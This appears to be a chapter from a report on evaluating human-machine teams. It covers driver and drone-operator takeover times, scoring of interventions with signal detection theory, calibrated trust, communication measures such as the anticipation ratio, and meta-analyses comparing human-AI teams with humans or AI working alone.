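Most of the numbers on handovers come from research on automated cars. Takeover time usually runs from the car's request until the driver starts to drive, but researchers disagree about what counts as starting. Some use the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer the first deliberate input, typically when the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. Testers have to specify the end point because drivers grab the wheel partly by reflex, and can do so well before they decide where to steer.

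Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all in driving simulators. According to Liang and colleagues, the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only on a screen. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing another visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

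In one study, drivers took an average of 19.8 seconds to take over, but the request started a 60-second countdown, so they could take their time. The longest times therefore don't show that drivers needed 20 seconds to react. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers distinguish the ability to take over from the motivation to do so. Similarly, the time the drone operator takes for a leisurely handover during a calm mission is a poor estimate of how fast the operator could respond near a tower.

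Takeover times in simulators may also differ from those on the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. It is therefore risky to copy a number from either setting into a requirement for another vehicle.

On the road, drivers often take over without a request from the car, so there is no request from which to start timing. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars controlled speed and steering under the driver's supervision. They analysed 6,206 of these in detail, excluding planned manoeuvres such as turns and lance changes. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged,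 so a log that recorded only the disengagement would have missed the start of most of these takeovers.

A drone log should record the operator's first input separately from the transfer of authority. For handovers back to the software, testers should log both when the operator releases the controls and when obstacle avoidance resumes, to detect any gap between the two.

### Time needed and time available

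A takeover time means little unless testers compare it with the time the situation allows, which driving researchers call the time budget. Suppose drone 3 is flying at 10 metres per second towards a tower 80 metres away when the alert sounds. It needs 10 metres to stop, so the operator must start braking within 70 metres, or seven seconds. In 20 illustrative trials, the operator's average of four seconds is well within that budget, but three trials take nine seconds, so the drone hits the tower in 15 per cent of the trials.

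Skewed results like these are common. Liang and colleagues report that a minority of drivers typically need much longer than average, so a time budget based on the mean will be too short for them. Testers should report the share of handovers completed in time and how long the slowest ones took. They should also vary the workload. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers' average takeover time rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

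The budget must also leave time to assess the situation and manoeuvre after the first input. Driving studies have recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and 7 seconds is a common choice. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times in these studies from the recommended budgets and found an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of the recommended time was for what drivers do after taking over.

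Liang and colleagues describe an inverted-U relation between the time budget and outcomes. Outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, then worsen if it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They propose setting the budget to each driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. This would suit a drone operator whose workload changes from minute to minute, but underestimating the takeover time could leave a busy operator with too little time.

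### Handover quality

Handover quality covers how safely and smoothly the machine behaves during and after the transfer of control. A fast handover can still be a bad one, since an operator who takes control within a second may steer the drone away from a tower and into a power line.

Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of takeover performance, including acceleration, lane position, workload and comfort, and found no generally accepted criterion. Earlier, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues described how the lack of standard measures made findings difficult to combine. The indicators can also conflict. Some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision (the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed of approach) as a sign of a good takeover. Others object that drivers may achieve it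 by braking so sharply that the ride becomes unpleasant.

Wang and Zhou's data illustrate why measurement has to continue after the transfer. In 2,031 of their takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before, so a test that ended at disengagement would have missed the most dangerous moment. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. These figures do not prove that the handovers caused the danger, because drivers tend to take over when a gap is already shrinking and brakes need time to work.

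For the drones, testers could record the smallest distance to an obstacle in the ten seconds after each handover, the sharpest change of speed, and whether the operator reversed the first command. They should choose the indicators and their limits beforehand, as with the tolerances for probe answers.

Activity logs are needed even when operators score well on awareness probes. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving (2025)* cites studies in which drivers with better situational awareness put their hands back on the wheel sooner but did not always take over faster or better. Mental load and stress appeared to matter more for takeover quality.

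### Scoring interventions

Handover measures cover only the occasions when someone took control. To find out whether the operator intervened on the right occasions, testers can use signal detection theory. Psychologists use it to measure separately how well people distinguish a signal from noise and how readily they report one. Here, the signal is a drone that needs help.

In an illustrative simulator test, the drones reach 100 scripted decision points. At 20 of them, a drone will fail unless the operator intervenes, and at the other 80 it will succeed without intervention.

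| | Operator intervenes | Operator does not intervene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention needed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Intervention not needed | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The hit rate is 16 / 20 = 0.80, and the false-alarm rate is 8 / 80 = 0.10. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the two after a conversion:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.84 − (−1.28) ≈ 2.1

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve below which that proportion of the area lies. A d′ of zero would mean the operator intervened equally often whether or not a drone needed help. The percentage of correct decisions is less informative, because this operator scores 88 per cent, but one who never touched the controls would score 80 per cent and let all 20 failures happen.

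Suppose a second operator makes 19 of the 20 needed interventions and 25 of the 80 unneeded ones. The rates are 0.95 and 0.31, and d′ is again about 2.1. The second operator is no better at recognising trouble but intervenes more readily. Testers can measure this readiness with the criterion, c, which is minus half the sum of the two z values. Lower values mean greater readiness, and c is 0.22 for the first operator and −0.58 for the second. The better choice of operator depends on whether a missed failure crashes a drone or loses a minute of searching. If neither operator is good enough, a clearer display might raise d′, while telling operators to be more careful would probably change only c.

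The hardest part is deciding which interventions were needed. A successful intervention prevents the failure that would have proved it necessary, so it may look like interference in the log alone. In a simulator, testers can rerun the mission from the same moment without the operator's command. They should also set a deadline for each decision point and count any later intervention as a miss, since it came too late to help.

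With only twenty needed interventions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate would run from about 56 to 94 per cent, even if the interventions were independent. A perfect score makes d′ infinite, so analysts commonly add half an event to each cell of the table before calculating it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention (2026)*, the timing of interventions varied significantly with both the scenario and the operator's expertise, and the scenario had the larger effect. An average from one easy scenario, or from the engineers who built the system, would therefore be a poor guide to how rescue operators will intervene.

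### Reliance and calibrated trust

Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the machine. The first operator's four missed interventions show overreliance, and the eight unneeded ones show underreliance. Unlike a trust scale, these counts measure what the operator did against what the drones could do.

To measure calibration, testers have to compare the operator's acceptance rate with the software's accuracy under each set of conditions. Suppose 95 per cent of the drones' casualty marks are correct at night but only 70 per cent at noon, when the rubble is hot. An operator who accepts about 95 per cent of the marks at both times is relying on the software too much at noon. If the operator accepts 70 per cent at noon, testers still have to check which marks were accepted, because an operator who rejected marks at random, including those for real casualties, could produce the same percentage.

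Researchers sometimes treat behaviour as a direct sign of trust. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) had people work with four simulated drone agents that photographed and classified soldiers. They scored distrust by counting the photographs each participant took by hand. This measure is unobtrusive and easy to log, but participants might also take photographs out of curiosity or to stay busy. The researchers removed six people as outliers on their trust and distrust scores, and 41 participants remained after these and other exclusions. Removing extreme scores can make averages more stable, but in a study of trust it may also remove the people whose reliance is most poorly calibrated.

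### What to log in each loop mode

The log entries testers need depend on whether the machine waits for a person. In Rebensky and colleagues' consent condition, the agent preselected a classification and the participant had to confirm it, which put the participant in the loop. In their veto condition, the agent classified the target on its own and the participant could change the result, which put the participant on the loop.

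| Operator's position | What to log | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | When the request and evidence appeared, what the operator opened, the decision and its time | Correct approvals and rejections, decision time, time the drone spent waiting |
| On the loop | When the problem began, the alert, the first input, the command and the drone's response | Needed and unneeded interventions, time left when the command took effect |
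| Out of the loop | The last order and its limits, when contact ended and returned, the drone's actions in between | Breaches of the limits, time without contact, time to regain control |

A person in the loop may approve requests without examining them. An operator who confirms a casualty half a second after the image appears has hardly had time to look at it. A high approval rate is ambiguous because it could also mean that the software is excellent. Testers can tell whether the operator is checking by inserting some marks they know are wrong and counting how many the operator rejects.

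When a person on the loop does not intervene, they might have agreed with the software or might not have noticed what it was about to do. In one of Cummings and Mitchell's conditions, the software announced that it was about to arm or fire a weapon and gave the operator 30 seconds to veto the action. To tell agreement from a missed message, testers therefore need to include some proposed actions that clearly deserve a veto. Even in this highly automated condition, predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent when Cummings and Mitchell included waiting, because operators still overlooked other problems.

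When the operator is out of the loop, no record of their behaviour can show that they control what the drone is doing at that moment. Testers can check whether the drone kept to the limits people set beforehand. They can also measure how long the operator needs after contact returns to learn what happened and give a sensible command.

Since software can log almost everything, testers have to be selective. In *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) recommend at least one measure from each of five classes: mission effectiveness, the machine's behaviour, the person's behaviour, the mental and physical states behind that behaviour, and collaboration. When they reviewed their own laboratory's experiments, they found plenty of reaction times and accuracy scores, many of them redundant, but too few measures of how people divided their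 attention or worked with the machines.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in international debates about autonomous weapons, and researchers now also apply it to cars and other machines. It has no agreed definition. In an influential account from 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

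Those who favour measurement can argue that a requirement doesn't protect people if nobody can test whether it has been met. A manufacturer can put a person in front of a screen and declare that the person is in control, but testers can find from a log that the person had three seconds to stop the machine and needed five. Liang and colleagues place the start of meaningful human control at the end of the takeover time, when the driver makes a first deliberate input. Testers can record that moment and compare it with a deadline.

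The opposing argument is that such a moment marks only physical control. The driver's first input may be a panicked swerve, and a drone operator can approve a casualty mark promptly without understanding why the software made it. Logs also omit much of what matters for responsibility. Two operators may have identical records even though one was free to reject the software's advice and the other expected a reprimand for every delay. An investigator would have to examine their training, their instructions and how their organisation treats people who reject the advice to distinguish the two cases. According to the philosophers' account, control may also rest partly with designers and commanders who never appear in the operator's log.

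Performance measurements can rule out meaningful control, but the critics are right that they cannot establish it. An operator who cannot act before the drone reaches the tower has no control over that collision, whatever their job description. Ample time and a d′ of 2.1 would remove one objection, but questions about understanding, freedom to refuse and responsibility would remain.

The numbers also don't show how much control is enough. Catching 16 of 20 failures might be acceptable if each failure means a few minutes of lost searching, but not if it means firing at the wrong target. A supporter of measurement could reply that every safety standard depends on a similar judgement, and that publishing the miss rate at least lets others challenge that judgement.

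## Message and coordination records as measures of collaboration

An operator can pass every test of control and still collaborate badly. Suppose an operator pulls a drone away from a tower in time but doesn't tell the medics that the drone has stopped watching their route. The activity log records a successful intervention, but the medics enter an area that nobody is watching. To measure collaboration, testers need to record what team members told one another and when, and how they coordinated their actions.

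### Coding messages

Testers start with a time-stamped record of every message, including the sender, the recipient and the moment the recipient opened it. Two people then sort the messages into categories with written definitions. The main distinction is between pushed information, which a team member volunteers, and requested or "pulled" information, which someone has to ask for. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, used five codes, shown here with invented examples from the drone team:

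| Code | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Status update | Push | "Drone 2 is leaving the school roof" |
| Suggestion | Push | "Try the north entrance" |
| Planning ahead | Push | "If I lose a drone, I'll call you by radio" |
| Inquiry about others' status | Pull | "Where is drone 4 now?" |
| Repeated request | Pull | "Again, where is drone 4?" |

Testers check the coding with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often two coders agree than they would by chance:

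kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90 per cent of messages and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Johnson and colleagues' two coders worked live during the missions and reached a kappa of 0.83 for pushes and 0.87 for pulls, so trained observers can apply these codes consistently.

### The anticipation ratio

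The anticipation ratio is the number of pushes divided by the number of pulls. If the drone team pushes information 90 times in a mission and requests it 45 times, the ratio is 90 / 45 = 2.0. A high ratio suggests that team members know what the others need before anyone has to ask.

The ratio of pushes to pulls depends on the coding rules. If an answer to a question counts as a push, a team that answers every question but volunteers no information will score 1.0. Automatic messages can also inflate the ratio. If each of the four drones reports its battery level every ten seconds, the reports add 960 pushes over a 40-minute mission and raise the ratio from 2.0 to 23.3, although the team is collaborating no better. Testers should therefore leave out routine reports, or count only the messages that the recipient needed. They should also report both counts with the ratio, because a team with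 only ten pushes and five pulls also scores 2.0.

### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

Much of the evidence on these measures comes from a simulator at Arizona State University in which a crew of three flies one drone and photographs targets. The crew communicates by typed messages. The navigator sends the pilot information about the next target, the pilot and photographer negotiate the height and speed, and the photographer then tells the others whether the picture was good.

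Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, compared three kinds of pilot, with ten crews for each. The first was a synthetic teammate, a computer model of human thinking that could read and write simple messages. The second was an inexperienced participant, and the third was a researcher who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. Every crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

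| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target efficiency (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Inquiries, first and last mission | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The mission scores of the crews with synthetic pilots and those with inexperienced human pilots did not differ significantly, but their target efficiency did. Target efficiency falls by one point for every second a crew spends near a target and by 200 points for a missed photograph. A tester who looked only at the mission score would have concluded that the synthetic pilot was as good a teammate as a human novice.

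Cooke and colleagues conclude that the crews with a synthetic pilot did more pulling than pushing. Their figures support this only in part. These crews sent the fewest status updates and repeated the most requests, but they made far fewer inquiries than the others in the first mission. Dividing the status updates by the average of the two inquiry figures gives roughly 2.6 for the synthetic pilot, 1.8 for the novice and 1.7 for the expert, which is the reverse of their order in target efficiency. The calculation is crude because it leaves out three of the five codes and the middle missions, but it illustrates how a crew that communicates little can still have a high ratio of updates to inquiries.

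The comparison has other weaknesses. The synthetic pilot broke down in four missions, and the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically. Participants also had to write to the synthetic pilot in a fixed format, which may have discouraged them from writing. The expert pilot's script required good communication, which explains part of the difference in messages. The better target results are stronger evidence that one well-timed communicator can help a whole crew, because the script did not dictate them.

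### Training a crew to anticipate

Johnson and colleagues tested whether a crew would keep up such habits after the expert's example ended. Thirty crews used the same simulator. Each had two participants and a pilot they believed to be a computer, although it was a researcher following a script. Ten crews received each kind of training:

- In coordination training, the pilot waited only 20 seconds before sending or requesting essential information, instead of the usual 60. This lasted for a single practice mission.
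- In trust training, participants learned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. During practice it was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted them to send the message again.
- Control training covered only the basic tasks.

The crews then flew five missions, and the last four included failures. Some were pilot failures, such as misunderstanding a message, and others were equipment failures, such as a blank display or a broken message channel.

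Crews with coordination training had higher anticipation ratios than crews with trust training or the control group. They were also more efficient at targets than the control group, but not significantly more efficient than the crews with trust training. Anticipation ratios rose over the five missions in all three groups, so testers who compare two designs need crews with equal experience.

Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and trust training to help with pilot failures. Instead, coordination training helped crews overcome pilot failures, and neither kind of training improved their handling of equipment failures. The researchers suggest that a broken channel forces a crew to send information by an unfamiliar route, whereas crews had practised only the usual one in training. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing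 the results, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

Agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot" stayed fairly steady in crews given trust training but ended lower in the other groups. A longer trust questionnaire showed no significant difference, and the trust-trained crews overcame no more failures than the control group. Only the pilot could steer in this task, so participants who distrusted it had no alternative.

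The study gives testers useful evidence that the anticipation ratio responds to a real change in how a teammate communicates. A high ratio in routine work is much weaker evidence that the team will cope when its usual channel fails. To test that, the drone team's testers would have to cut the radio channel between the operator and the medics and see whether the coordinator relays the messages.

### The order of messages

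Counts ignore order, which matters when one person's work depends on another's. Cooke and colleagues describe a coordination score for each photograph:

coordination score = time from information to feedback / time from negotiation to feedback

If the navigator sends the target details at 0 seconds, negotiation starts at 30 and feedback comes at 50, the score is the 50 seconds from details to feedback divided by the 20 seconds from negotiation to feedback, or 2.5. A score below 1 means that negotiation started before the details arrived. The score describes a crew's timing but does not measure how good that timing is. Crews that typed their messages scored lower than crews that spoke, but Cooke and colleagues caution that this does not mean the speakers coordinated better.

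Recurrence analysis detects repeated patterns over a whole mission. An analyst labels each message by its sender, such as a drone, the operator or a medic, then compares every position in the sequence with every later one and marks each pair that has the same sender. Determinism is the percentage of these marks that belong to a repeated run of at least two messages.

| Sequence | Matching pairs of positions | Determinism |
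|---|---|---|
| D O M D O M | 1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6 | 100% |
| D O M M D O | 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 4 | 67% |
| D O M O D M | 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 3 and 6 | 0% |

In the top row, "D O M" occurs twice, so all three matches are part of one run. In the middle row, "D O" occurs twice but the match between the two M's is not part of a run, so two of the three matches count. In the bottom row, no run repeats. All three sequences contain two messages from each member, so counting each member's messages would not distinguish them.

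A team that is too rigid repeats the same exchange when the situation calls for a different one. For example, the drones keep reporting, the operator keeps confirming and the medics keep acknowledging, even after a crane has blocked the medics' road and someone should be asking for a new route. In a team that is too loose, nobody can predict who will pass on a confirmed location, so some locations reach the medics twice and others never do.

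In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) applied the method to the Arizona State crews. They recorded whether each of the three members sent a message in each minute of a mission, then looked for patterns that recurred in all three records at once. In the experiment with three kinds of pilot, they describe the crews with a synthetic pilot as rigid (determinism of 52 per cent in the example crew), those with an expert as in between (47 per cent) and those with a novice as unstable (34 per cent). The crews with moderate stability performed best.

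This only weakly supports the idea that moderate stability is itself beneficial, because those crews also had an expert pilot. The percentages are also not comparable between experiments. In another experiment, the less predictable of two example crews had 46 per cent determinism and the other had 78 per cent. In a third, the paper calls the better of two crews more rigid, although its determinism was lower, at 48 per cent against 54. The rigid crew's patterns also came largely from periods when nobody sent anything, which makes the measure harder to interpret.

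The choice of analysis can also change the result. In one experiment, researchers told half of 20 crews that their human pilot was a computer. Demir and colleagues report that communication in these crews was more stable, but Cooke and colleagues analysed the sequence of senders and recipients in the same experiment and found no significant difference in determinism. A tester could reasonably use recurrence analysis to find stretches of a mission worth replaying, but not to set a pass mark. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a 2020 US Army report on robotic combat vehicles, says that its proposed measures of team interaction still need empirical tests.

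### Fluency in joint actions

Much collaboration happens without messages, as when one person holds a plank while another saws it. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency*, defines fluency as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities" and gives four objective measures of it for people and robots that share a workspace. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) expresses each measure as a percentage of total task time.

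Suppose one casualty check takes 100 seconds. The drone approaches and photographs a warm spot in the first 40 seconds. The operator studies the image from 45 to 60 seconds and partway through asks for another angle, so the drone moves again from 55 to 90. The operator confirms the casualty between 94 and 100.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | The person is not active | 79% |
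| Robot idle time | The robot is not active | 25% |
| Concurrent activity | Both are active at once | 5% |
| Functional delay | Time between the end of one party's action and the start of the other's | 4% |

The functional delay consists of a five-second wait, a five-second overlap that counts as negative, and a four-second wait. Without the negative value it would be 9 per cent, so testers have to state whether they count overlaps as negative. *MAD-TN* (2019) adds two measures. Concurrent inactivity is the time when nobody is working, which is also 9 per cent here. Resource delay is the time between someone being ready to use a shared resource, such as a battery charger, and the resource becoming free.

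Human idle time is hard to interpret when one person supervises several machines, because the operator who is "idle" for 79 seconds may be checking the other three drones. Testers would have to calculate idle time across all four drones before treating it as wasted. Functional delay is easier to interpret because a drone that has finished its photograph is waiting for a decision.

The measures are only loosely related to how fluent a team looks. In Hoffman's study, people watched a simulated person and robot. Human idle time and functional delay correlated with the viewers' ratings of fluency, but robot idle time and concurrent activity did not. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, repeated the test with videos of a real robot arm and about 50 online viewers for each measure. Viewers rated eight statements after each video, and most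 ratings did not change with the measures.

The clearest effect was that viewers agreed more that the team worked fluently together when concurrent activity in the videos rose from 28 to 49 per cent and concurrent inactivity fell from 5 to 3 per cent. Weiss and colleagues changed both measures at once, so they cannot tell which one mattered. The viewers also took no part in the work they judged. A tester who wants to know whether the drone operator finds the collaboration smooth should ask the operator, and use the timing measures to find where the team loses time.

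### A robot navigator on a rescue team

Replacing a person with a machine can change how the rest of the team works, even if the machine gives identical advice. *When robots reshape teams* (Spenceley and Mehta, 2026) tested this in a virtual building with 16 victims. Participants worked in pairs, one as mission commander and the other as safety officer. Their navigator was either a researcher posing as another participant or a robot that a researcher secretly controlled. Both navigators gave the same prompts, and only when asked. The study recruited 42 people, or 21 pairs, although the paper also reports 22 pairs. Each pair did three-minute searches with both navigators.

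Mission commanders trusted the robot less than the human navigator. Safety officers, who had little to do with the navigator, showed no significant difference in trust. Teams found an average of 4.72 victims with the human and 4.21 with the robot, a difference that was also not significant (p = 0.18). The two kinds of team may still have performed differently. The reported statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.3 fewer victims with the robot to 0.3 more, and finding one fewer would matter a great deal in a search that finds fewer than five.

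The communication records differed more clearly. "Stopped communication" averaged about one second with the human navigator and six with the robot. The paper's methods section defines this measure as the time during which the team stopped communicating, but the text beside the results defines it as the time the team stood still to discuss what to do next. The longer time with the robot would mean that teams talked less under the first definition, but that they paused longer to talk under the second. The numbers of requests for directions and hazard reports did not differ significantly, so they do not show which interpretation is correct.

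Spenceley and Mehta also recorded electrical brain activity and found slightly greater synchrony between the two participants at a few electrode sites when they worked with the robot. Teams with more synchrony overall found fewer victims. This resembles the result for the rigid crews in the drone simulator, but the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons. The fall in the commanders' trust is better supported, and it suggests that drone testers should analyse each role separately, because an average over the operator, the coordinator and the medics could hide one person's distrust.

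### Whether more communication means better teamwork

Some evidence suggests that good teams talk more. The crews with an expert pilot sent the most status updates and took photographs most efficiently. Demir and colleagues report that in the experiment with three kinds of pilot, pushing information correlated positively with team performance and with responses to unexpected events. In their comparison of two crews under failures, the better crew sent more messages during every failure. The weaker crew's navigator sent no messages while the pilot was malfunctioning.

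Cooke and colleagues counted every message in the 20 crews with human pilots and found that crews that sent more tended to perform slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.34. With 20 crews, a correlation must be at least about 0.44 in either direction to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the true relation could be zero or mildly positive. The result is still hard to reconcile with a strong general benefit from sending more messages. It does not prove that messages do harm, because a crew that is already in trouble has more to discuss.

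The kind of message appears to matter more than the number of messages. Crews that gave more suggestions did worse at individual targets, even though suggestions count as pushes in the anticipation ratio. But crews did better when an observer rated them highly for sending the right information to the right person in time and without repetition. The observers gave these ratings after the crew had photographed the target, so a good photograph may have raised the ratings. In an earlier experiment, recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open typed messages, and performance improved as this delay shortened.

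Message volume is a poor measure of collaboration, and a high anticipation ratio is only somewhat better. Testers can measure collaboration more closely by adapting the essential elements of information that Green and colleagues suggest for operational tests, and specifying who needs each fact and by when. Suppose that in a series of simulator missions, rubble blocks the medics' route 20 times, and each time they need a warning within 30 seconds. If the warning arrives in time on 16 occasions, the team scores 80 per cent, however many other messages it sends. Testers can then use a probe question to check whether the medics took in the warning and know, as the operator does, that the route is blocked.

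### Teammates built on language models

The synthetic pilot needed messages in a fixed format. A teammate built on a large language model can read ordinary sentences, which removes that requirement but changes what several of the measures mean.

The share of needed facts that arrive in time carries over best, because it does not depend on how the teammate produces its messages. Testers should also check each fact against ground truth, since a confident, well-written message can be wrong. For the anticipation ratio, coders should count needed facts instead of messages, because one long message might contain ten facts of which the medics need only one. Otherwise, a verbose model could raise its ratio while the medics spend their time reading.

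Among the fluency measures, functional delay still captures how long people and the software wait for each other, but robot idle time means little for a program that can handle several requests at once. Recurrence analysis requires only the sender and time of each message, so it would run unchanged, but one-minute intervals may be too coarse. If a teammate sends something every minute, its entry is the same for every minute of the mission, so the record doesn't show how it responds to the others. Testers would need to use shorter intervals or record what each message was for.

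## Comparing the team with the human alone and the machine alone

Good awareness and timely warnings do not guarantee good results, so testers also run outcome experiments, which compare the team with one or more baselines on the same task. In the human-alone baseline for the drone search, the operator studies the thermal images without the software's marks. In the machine-alone baseline, the medics go to every spot the software marks.

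### Two kinds of benefit

Suppose the operator alone finds 60 per cent of casualties, the drones alone find 70 per cent and the team finds 68 per cent (all figures for the drone team are illustrative). The team beats the operator by eight percentage points, a gain that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call "human augmentation". It falls two points short of the drones, so it does not achieve what they call "human-AI synergy", which is a gain over the better of the two working alone.

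People usually hope for synergy from a team. The National Academies committee includes it in its description of an effective human-AI team, which "raises performance beyond that of either entity". *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives a common formal version, in which the team's average loss (a score for its errors) must be strictly lower than both the human's and the AI's.

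Augmentation is the more relevant claim when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If medics may go only to locations that a person has confirmed, using the drones alone is not an option, and the team's 68 per cent is better than the human's 60. Testers should still measure the drones alone, because the comparison shows that requiring human confirmation means finding two fewer casualties in every hundred.

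That drawback may be acceptable if unaided drones would also send the medics to dozens of warm rocks. A comparison that counts only the casualties found would miss this benefit of the operator's checks. The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot search competition, penalised false reports by limiting the total number of reports each team could submit. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* that teams in the final had only 45 reports for 40 hidden objects, so operators reviewed every detection before submitting it.

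To find out how much better a team could be, testers need to know which casualties each member finds. For 100 casualties, the results might be:

| | Drones find | Drones miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator finds | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Operator misses | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Researchers use the term "oracle" for an imaginary judge who always chooses the correct answer when the human and the machine differ. An oracle would find 45 + 15 + 25 = 85 casualties. The real team finds 68, so it misses 17 that at least one of its members could find alone.

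### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put accuracy, error and quality on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
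|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, human stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced open-ended content in creation tasks. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

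One of the studies shows why it matters who is stronger alone. It used the same design for several tasks, and the AI was 73 per cent accurate in both of these:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This judgement was important because the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they analysed. As in the hotel review case, the drone operator makes the final decision but judges less well than the machine.

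Part of the average shortfall may be a statistical artefact. Suppose the person, the machine and the team would each find 65 per cent of casualties in the long run, and chance gives each measured result a standard deviation of five points. The higher of the person's and the machine's results will average nearly 68 per cent, so the team will appear to fall about three points short. This bias is small when one of them is far better than the other, so it is unlikely to explain the whole loss when the machine is much stronger.

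Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average poorly predicts how any particular team will perform. Only three experiments assigned the human and the AI separate subtasks in advance, although many human-autonomy teams divide their work this way.

### Experiments with generative AI

In October 2026, the same researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find papers, screen them and extract results. The system adds new studies as they appear, and by publication it held 1,955 results from 420 papers. It covers only peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI, so it shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis.

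Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or machine alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the larger shortfall is not good evidence that teamwork has got worse. Removing unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains.

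Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how the AI performed alone. The other 397 (88 per cent) could not have shown that the team performed worse than the AI alone.

Teams with some division of labour showed more augmentation and more synergy. This is encouraging for drone teams, in which software plans routes and a person judges images. However, Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

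*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examined why combining human and AI judgements is difficult, using questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 per cent correctly, and the majority answer of several people was correct on 49.9 per cent. A rule that chose between them according to their confidence reached 69.3 per cent. The gain was small because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were.

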